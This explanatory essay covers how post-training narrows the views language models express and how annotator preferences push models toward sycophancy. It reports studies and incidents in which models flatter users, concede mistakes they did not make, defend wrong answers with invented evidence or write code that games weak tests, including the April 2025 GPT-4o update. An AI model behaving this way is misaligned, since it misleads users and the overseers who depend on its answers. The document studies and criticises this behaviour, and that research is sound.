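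For most other purposes, the best model would adapt to the person. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates a model's default, which is what it says when it knows nothing about the user, from its steerability, which is its ability to take another perspective when asked. An assistant may reasonably suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it stops when the user mentions being vegan. On this view, a lopsided default is a serious fault only if users can't easily override it.

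### Whether training destroys other views

Dierking and colleagues tested this with CDEval, a set of questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, then checked each copy's answers both by default and when a prompt asked for a particular end. They kept some questions, and two whole topics (work and family), out of training.

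The experiments used supervised tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, on versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. In every case the model's default moved towards the end it was trained towards, even when the original model had leaned the other way. With supervised tuning, the models chose that end on nearly all the held-out questions early in the first pass through the data.

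The models also became harder to steer. Before training, they could answer from either end when asked, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever end the prompt asked for. For DPO and RLHF, steerability fell more when the KL penalty was weaker. It fell later in free-form answers, and some models that would no longer choose the opposite answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words.

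When a model failed to follow the request, it usually also failed to recognise which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Less often, it identified that answer correctly but did not give it. Training the models only to recognise which answer matched which view restored much of their steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. This suggests that a developer can keep a chosen default without giving up the model's ability to express other views.

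The design separates the effect of the training method from that of everything before it, because each run starts from a known model and the researchers can follow the change step by step. But in the main experiments the preferred answer won every comparison by design, so the models learned from a unanimous signal rather than a 66% majority, and the results are not evidence about annotator pools. Supervised tuning, which involves no preference comparisons, had the same effects as RLHF and DPO.

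### Evidence that trained models lose variety

Robert Kirk and colleagues made an early attempt to find which stage of training reduces variety. They trained LLaMA 7B to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised it with RLHF on about 64,000 preference comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after, and compared the sets by how many different word sequences they contained, how far apart their meanings were, and how often the summaries contradicted one another.

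RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike on the first two measures but did not meaningfully change contradictions. Both models started from the same supervised tuning, so this comparison isolates the effect of preference optimisation. It does not measure what supervised tuning had already removed from the original LLaMA. The loss of variety across different posts was small. Best-of-16 with the same reward model kept at least as much variety across posts as the supervised model on those two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the loss.

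Two of Kirk and colleagues' results fit badly with a simple account. In a preliminary test of models that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and RLHF makes answers longer. More surprisingly, a heavier KL penalty further reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. The formula for the optimum implies that a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. Either training did not reach the optimum or something other than the balance between reward and penalty affected variety, and they leave the question open. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that supervised and reward-based tuning affect different kinds of variety: the spread of possible next words and the variety of whole answers.

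*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety from the pretrained model onwards. This was possible because the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of training. The Think models learned by imitating the step-by-step reasoning of two other AI models, while the Instruct models learned from several sources. Both then went through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

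| Line of models | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised tuning accounted for most of the loss of variety in both lines. DPO, the only stage that trains on preferences, reduced variety mainly where supervised tuning had left some. Models that skipped both stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety but were much less accurate. The two lines aren't cleanly comparable, because the Instruct line began from the Think model after its supervised tuning and then regained some variety. The training also didn't use a large pool of human annotators. Two AI models wrote the Think line's example answers, and another judged some of the preference pairs.

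Losing variety often improves the answers. On several tasks, part of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, and in creative writing both lines beat the pretrained model in more than 97% of comparisons while losing 63% of their variety. But on questions that test common misconceptions, the models converged on the misconception, so taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than a single attempt. The Think line lost 78% of its variety, among its steepest losses, on prompts from PRISM, where people disagree about values. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture how much the answers narrowed but not which views disappeared.

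### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different companies' models tend to give similar answers. One might expect the models to narrow in different directions if each developer's annotator pool were narrow in its own way. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot and asked 25 leading models to answer 100 of them 50 times each. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers across all 25 compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

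When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues include the scores for unrelated answers only as a guide to the scale. People answering the same question might also give similar answers. The study examined only finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of pretraining or supervised tuning. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possible causes. The similarity between different companies' models suggests that one company's choice of annotators is not the whole explanation, unless the companies' annotators share the same tastes.

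In their second experiment, 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and 25 people said which answer was better in each of 500 pairs. People were widely divided on many pairs. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, as well as from language models and AI judges. The scores followed human ratings less closely where people disagreed, and also where people rated the answers as about equally good.

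Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people value about equally. If so, optimisation would turn these spurious gaps into strong preferences, much as it does with small real ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because correlations fall when the answers being compared are nearly equal, even if the scores are just as accurate. The groups of ratings with the most disagreement are also small, from 15 to 120 of the 750 answers. The experiment tests reward models after training, so it can't show whether narrow pools caused the mismatch.

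### Methods that keep minority answers

The easiest remedy is to change how a finished model picks its words. Raising a model's temperature setting flattens the probabilities of possible next words. In the two-answer example, with an even reference model and β at 0.1, a temperature of 10 applied to whole answers would exactly undo the sharpening and restore 66%. But in practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, and high settings make the text incoherent. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method that adjusts to the model's confidence, at a temperature of 2, but similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of cases. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without their usual reasoning, accuracy fell and variety did not return.

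The alternative is to change the training, and Karouzos and colleagues list several proposals from 2024 to 2026, including forward KL penalties, a required minimum of entropy during reinforcement learning, and versions of preference optimisation that reward diversity. They conclude that more varied sources for supervised tuning would slow the loss of diversity, but that raising its final level probably requires changing the training algorithm. One change they suggest, dropping the KL penalty, is based on Olmo 3's final stage, in which a program checks the answers and many different answers can earn full reward. With a reward model trained on preferences, dropping the penalty would favour whichever answer scored highest, however small its lead.

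Dierking and colleagues take a more direct approach, in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises the usual penalised reward while limiting how far the model's mix of perspectives can stray from that target. They prove that the best model under this rule changes only the balance between perspectives, and chooses among answers within each one exactly as ordinary RLHF would. If the developer sets 66% for A and 34% for B, the model expresses B in about a third of its answers and is still more likely to produce the better-written defences of B.

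During training, an AI judge decides which perspective each answer expresses. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the model's default views on another closer to the target. The method depends on the judge recognising each perspective and on the developer knowing in advance which perspectives a question has.

It also moves the decision about proportions from the annotators to the developer. A developer who wants the target to follow public opinion would still need a representative sample, but the people in it would have a much simpler task than comparing responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the share who hold a view on one question to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

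## How annotators' preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Setting a target share for each view, as Dierking and colleagues propose, would not stop a model from flattering people. If 66% of users held view A, a model that agreed with every user would express A 66% of the time and meet a 66% target. A model is sycophantic when it fits its answers to the views of the person asking, so the relevant question about the training data is whether annotators reward agreement itself.

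### The lean towards agreement in Anthropic's data

Sharma and colleagues first tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had released by 2023. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the annotators' judgments.

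"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers that annotators had compared, from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. It then fitted a regression to estimate how much each quality raises an answer's chance of being preferred when the other qualities are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 qualities probably capture much of what a reward model learns from these annotators.

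Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement raised it from 50% to at most about 56%. Truthful answers also did better, and truth conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong. Part of the effect may be harmless, because GPT-4 counted respecting the user's preferences as agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, likewise found only a modest lean towards agreeable answers in three datasets, often where the user was right.

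Sharma and colleagues also compared truthful answers with agreeable ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Some answers only corrected the user, some explained the correction, and some agreed as persuasively as possible. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, though less often as the misconceptions got harder.

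The researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts for each sycophantic answer but did not describe any such selection for the corrections, so ordinary flattery would probably win less often than it did in this test. However, the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, and a person who held it might find agreement more appealing.

### Mixed results from optimisation

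If reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, optimising against them should make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. For comparison, they also used it with a preface in which the user asked for honesty and told the assistant to ignore the user's opinions. The answers selected without the preface were more sycophantic.

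Yet choosing from more answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured: shifting an answer towards the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It did not reduce biased feedback, meaning warmer comments on a text the user likes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes about poems both became more common. In an earlier 52-billion-parameter model, biased feedback and shifting answers towards the user's suggestion became more common, but repeating mistakes about poems showed no clear trend.

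Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised tuning must have contributed. The researchers also drew 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A reward model that always preferred the truth would still have chosen one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful in those cases.

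### How training magnifies a slight lean

Shapira and colleagues offer a theory that can account for both increases and decreases. Their measure, *a(x,y)*, is 1 if answer *y* endorses the user's false claim in prompt *x*, and 0 if it does not. At the end point of penalised training, the reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by *e*^(r/β) and rescaled by *Z(x)*. The model's rate of agreement therefore changes by

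$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(a=1)-\Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(a=1)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(a(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

Agreement becomes more common when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to get larger multipliers than correcting ones, and rarer when it is negative. The formula holds for any β.

When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, *e*^(r/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β and the change is approximately

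$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here *q* is the reference model's rate of agreement, and the two averages are the mean rewards of its agreeing and correcting answers. The direction of change depends only on which mean is higher.

That gap comes from the annotators. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds with which they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one:

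$$\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

The average runs over all pairs made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Shapira and colleagues call this the annotators' bias.

In one of their example prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction 56% of the time. The log-odds of that preference are 0.24. With β at 1, the approximation gives a rise in agreement of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.24, or 3.9 points, and the exact formula gives 4.1. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the user for different values of β.

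| Annotators choose the agreeing answer | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% of the time | 19.6% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 56% | 20.4% | 24% | 74% |

With strong optimisation, a 6-point lean towards agreement turns a model that nearly always corrects the user into one that usually doesn't. The calculation does not include the number of annotators.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a reference model confident of the facts, with *q* close to 0, should show almost no amplification. This holds when optimisation is weak, but less so when it is strong. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, annotators who preferred agreement 56% of the time would raise this to 10% at β = 0.1 and to 56% at β = 0.05.

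Best-of-N works the same way, except that it uses an answer's rank among the reference model's answers instead of the exponential. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, picking the best of ten answers raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 89%.

### When a majority for agreement is not enough

Annotators can choose agreeing answers over corrections more than half the time and still produce a reward model that scores agreeing answers lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and win 56% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth is extremely servile and wins only 2%. Agreeing answers then win 50.6% of the time overall, but their average log-odds are −0.17, because the servile answers' large negative log-odds outweigh the mild answers' small positive ones.

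The direction of change in this case also depends on β, with lower values meaning stronger optimisation. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 19.8% of the time with β at 10, 22% with β at 1, and 72% with β at 0.1. Weak optimisation responds to the average reward for agreeing, which the servile answers lower. Strong optimisation drops the servile answers and concentrates on the mild ones that earn the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards, so weak optimisation increases agreement and strong optimisation reduces it. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about heavier training.

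Annotators' preference for agreement is also less certain to carry over to the reward model when their choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward model still favours agreement if annotators' lean towards it is large compared with the misfit. But if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average misfit of 3 percentage points is enough to remove this guarantee for a lean of 56%.

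### Testing the theory on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with three open reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

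On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrective ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. But the result does show that a reward model's preference for or against agreement, measured on one language model's answers, carries over to another's.

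They also found that a Llama 3 model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from. This would not be expected from the number of prompts alone, since most favoured correction. The result is consistent with the theory if the gaps were larger on the minority of prompts that favoured agreement, but the model may also have been trained with a different reward model from the three they tested.

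The 30 to 40% figure also has limitations. The instruction to support the user could have produced more encouraging or confident prose, and the reward models may have scored that style rather than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. In some of their prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks about the assistant's favourite colour. Agreement is not sycophantic in either case, so if the reported rate includes such prompts, it overstates how often the reward models favoured errors. Finally, they tested finished reward models, not how annotators' choices shaped the rewards.

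### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues also work out how large their proposed penalty for endorsing a false claim should be. It lowers the answer's reward by an amount λ:

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}(x)}{m_{\text{correct}}(x)}\right\}$$

where *m* is the average value of *e*^(r/β) among the reference model's agreeing or correcting answers. In the muscle example, λ is 0.24, exactly the reward gap, and training with the corrected reward keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Among the agreeing answers, training still favours the better-written ones, and likewise among the corrections.

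The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the reference model already had. This is a limitation because Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. A separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false claims. That would hold average sycophancy steady but let it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

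In either form, the method needs a way to identify false claims and a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply a view without stating it, and an answer can endorse a view by omission. If the detector makes systematic errors, training will tend to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty of the same type reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Whether the more exact version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF has not been measured.

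### Kindness and shared mistakes

Annotators might favour agreement for two different reasons. They may know the user is wrong but prefer a supportive answer that spares the user embarrassment. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true to them. Shapira and colleagues describe both reasons but do not measure either.

There is some evidence that annotators prefer kindness in personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how chatbots protect users' self-image, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but did not differ significantly in how they treated the user's framing of the problem. This looks more like a preference for tact than for endorsement, although a reward model trained on such data could fail to distinguish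 the two.

Replacing the annotators would reduce agreement chosen out of kindness only if the new ones valued tact less, but agreement that comes from shared mistakes depends directly on who is in the pool. Suppose annotators who know the facts choose the answer that agrees with the user 35% of the time, out of kindness or carelessness, and those who share the user's misconception choose it 80% of the time. The pool as a whole then favors agreement if more than a third of its members have the misconception. If a quarter of the public has it, a representative pool chooses the agreeing answer 46% of the time, while a pool from a social group in which 60% have it chooses that answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that agrees 20% of the time, training on the representative pool's choices produces a model that agrees 5% of the time, and training on the other pool's choices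 produces one that agrees 97% of the time.

Pool size also matters. If 40 annotators were drawn at random from the same public, the share holding the misconception would exceed the one-third threshold by chance about one time in ten. With 400 annotators, this would almost never happen.

Similar annotators tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out when a developer combines their judgments. A varied pool helps when false beliefs differ between groups, but for misconceptions that most people share, a developer would need annotators who know the subject or can check the claims.

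### Judging answers to one's own questions

If shared mistakes are an important cause, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who asks why a harmless food is poisonous probably believes that it is, and is likely to favour an answer that assumes so. An independent annotator may not share that belief. Shapira and colleagues call judging by the prompt's writer "author-coupled" and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and language models than independent judging does.

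They did not test this conjecture. Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions experiment covers only independent judging, because the crowdworkers judged other people's mistakes. In the Anthropic comparisons in their regression, people judged answers to their own prompts, but nobody independent judged the same answers. Existing datasets include both arrangements, but they also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so a difference between them could not be attributed to who did the judging. A proper test would have the writer of each prompt and a stranger judge the same pair of answers, then train a reward model on each set of judgments.

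In the misconception example, 46% of choices favour agreement when independent annotators represent the public. The share rises to 80% when only people with the misconception write the prompt and judge the answers, even if users as a whole are perfectly representative. Recruiting more people, or a wider variety of people, would not change the 80% figure, because each person would still judge the questions that arise from their own beliefs. Chatbot users' votes are author-coupled by design, including those OpenAI used in the 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

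The effect could also be much smaller. A user who says "I think so, but I'm not sure" may be asking because they want to be corrected. Paid annotators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did for its helpfulness data, may also care little about the views they type.

### Answers that annotators cannot check

Annotators can also reward a wrong answer because they cannot tell it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) studied whether training teaches models to exploit this. They trained small open models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then hired people to evaluate the models' answers from before and after training.

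For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from unhurried judgments of arguments about such passages. The other had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because the evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

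The evaluators were 35 experienced readers from Upwork and 10 students who could program in Python. They had ten minutes for each program and three for each reading question, although the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. They earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how much more often they accepted answers after RLHF, and what share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
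|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, unhurried judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. Afterward, the reading models defended wrong choices with more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models to be correct instead, correctness improved and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often.

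In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead them.

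The figures from before RLHF depend less on the disputed training. Before RLHF, evaluators who were competent, paid for accuracy and trying hard still accepted 30 to 47% of the wrong answers. This is not sycophancy in the narrow sense, because no user had expressed a view. But the same weakness showed up on Sharma and colleagues' hardest misconceptions, where crowdworkers without internet access were more easily persuaded by a well-written error.

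Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments to improve reward models. This works only if each person is right more often than wrong. If each evaluator has a 41% chance of accepting a wrong answer and they judge independently, a majority of five accepts it 33% of the time. If the chance is 65%, a majority of five accepts it 76% of the time, and a larger pool would accept it even more often. Giving evaluators more time or better tools, or using expert annotators, would help more.

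### Annotators under strain

Working conditions might also push many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods judging distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Unlike sycophancy, this preference would not depend on whether an answer endorses the user's beliefs. It would also change with the annotator's working conditions, as a stable taste would not.

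A large annotator pool would not remove a shift toward comforting answers caused by strain. Suppose annotators make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The average share of judgments favoring that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many people take part. A reward model would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than the alternative. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

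Shared conditions also make the annotators' judgments less independent. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200, each group sharing managers and schedules, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments give only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Recruiting from more countries or collecting more judgments would not fix this if all the annotators worked under the same conditions.

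These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators who compare chatbot answers, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content. They predict that a model affected by strained annotators would be unusually quick to comfort users who write about loss, loneliness or crisis, but would answer neutral questions normally. Outsiders could look for that pattern in public models, though a company might also have designed its model to be comforting. The most direct test is whether annotators' preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but only the companies have the records needed to run it.

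## Whether larger and more varied pools reduce sycophancy

If narrow annotator pools were the main cause of sycophancy, training a model on the judgments of a very large number of people should reduce it. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally came close to testing this, and its model became more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

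OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. After supervised tuning, OpenAI trains ChatGPT models against several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the votes probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

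A change in weights can have this effect even if nobody's judgments change. OpenAI gave no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose corrections score 0.2 points above agreeing answers on the primary signal, but 0.6 points below them on user votes. If votes count for 10% of the total, corrections lead by 0.12 points. If votes count for 40%, agreeing answers lead by 0.12. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time, the trained model would agree with them 7% of the time at the lower vote weight and 45% at the higher one.

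OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

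The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same judgments as the new reward signal. If users like being agreed with, they will favor agreeable responses in both training and the test. A larger A/B test would have measured that approval more precisely but produced the same result.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. To change who supplies the judgments, it planned to let users who opt in try some models and comment on them before launch, and to explore ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

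About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them voted, but the votes could have come from far more people than any team of contractors. The episode shows that collecting feedback from a huge user base does not prevent sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that the votes caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI changed several things together, described its diagnosis as preliminary, and published no results for the same update without the votes. Users also chose whether to vote, so those who did may have liked agreement more than users in general.

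### Filtering out careless votes

Companies still have good reasons to use their customers' judgments, as ChatGPT does when it shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that full-time annotators are expensive and may know little about the subjects users raise, whereas users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and a company can't insert test questions to identify those who don't.

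Cai and Li's remedy is to take the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should pick the stronger model more often, while those who click at random should pick each half the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and drops those who seem careless.

Filtering out inattentive voters removes noise but keeps any taste that attentive users share. Suppose half of all voters click at random and 60% of the rest prefer the more flattering of two answers. The raw votes favour flattery by 55 to 45. After perfect filtering they favour it by 60 to 40, so a model trained on the filtered votes would be more flattering.

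### The lean towards agreement in three datasets

OpenAI has not released its users' votes, but public datasets allow a similar measurement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Chatbot Arena's votes, and Community Alignment, whose annotators live in five countries. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI judge gave each claim a label, such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 answers, the judge matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

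The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap (points) | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
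| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Two other AI judges also found a positive gap in every dataset and the smallest one in Community Alignment. The gap depended heavily on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
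| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits Anthropic's data fairly well but Chatbot Arena less well, because the widest gap in the table is for moral claims that the judge considered invalid. The check with other judges covered only the overall gaps, so these more detailed results depend on a single AI judge.

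Some of the preference for agreement is healthy, since annotators in all three datasets tended to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, 6.3% of pairs had such a challenge only in the rejected answer, and 2.2% had one only in the preferred answer.

Agreeing with a claim is harmful when the claim needed correcting. In Anthropic's data, only the preferred answer made this mistake in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. In the other 85%, the two answers did not differ on this point. Where they did differ, annotators chose the wrongly agreeable answer 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

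The first two figures are close to the 56% in the earlier muscle-and-fat example, where strong optimisation raised a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 74%. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can magnify such a bias, so a small gap in the data could still lead to a large one in the finished model. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these datasets, and the answers in such pairs may also differ in length or quality.

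### What could explain the contrast

Community Alignment's overall gap is about a seventh of the gap in Anthropic's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three of whom also helped create Community Alignment, suggest that representative annotator pools may better capture people's dislike of unwarranted agreement. The datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

The datasets differ in both the users' claims and the answers offered. In Anthropic's data, 92% of examples included a factual claim and 13% a claim about the user's own character or abilities, compared with 59% and 37% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, while Community Alignment offers four answers, and in 70% of its pairs the judge found both equally agreeable. Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Anthropic's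 data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so the frequent ties account for some of the contrast but not all of it.

Instructions may also matter. Anthropic asked its annotators to choose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own, and Chatbot Arena's voters were real users with their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind.

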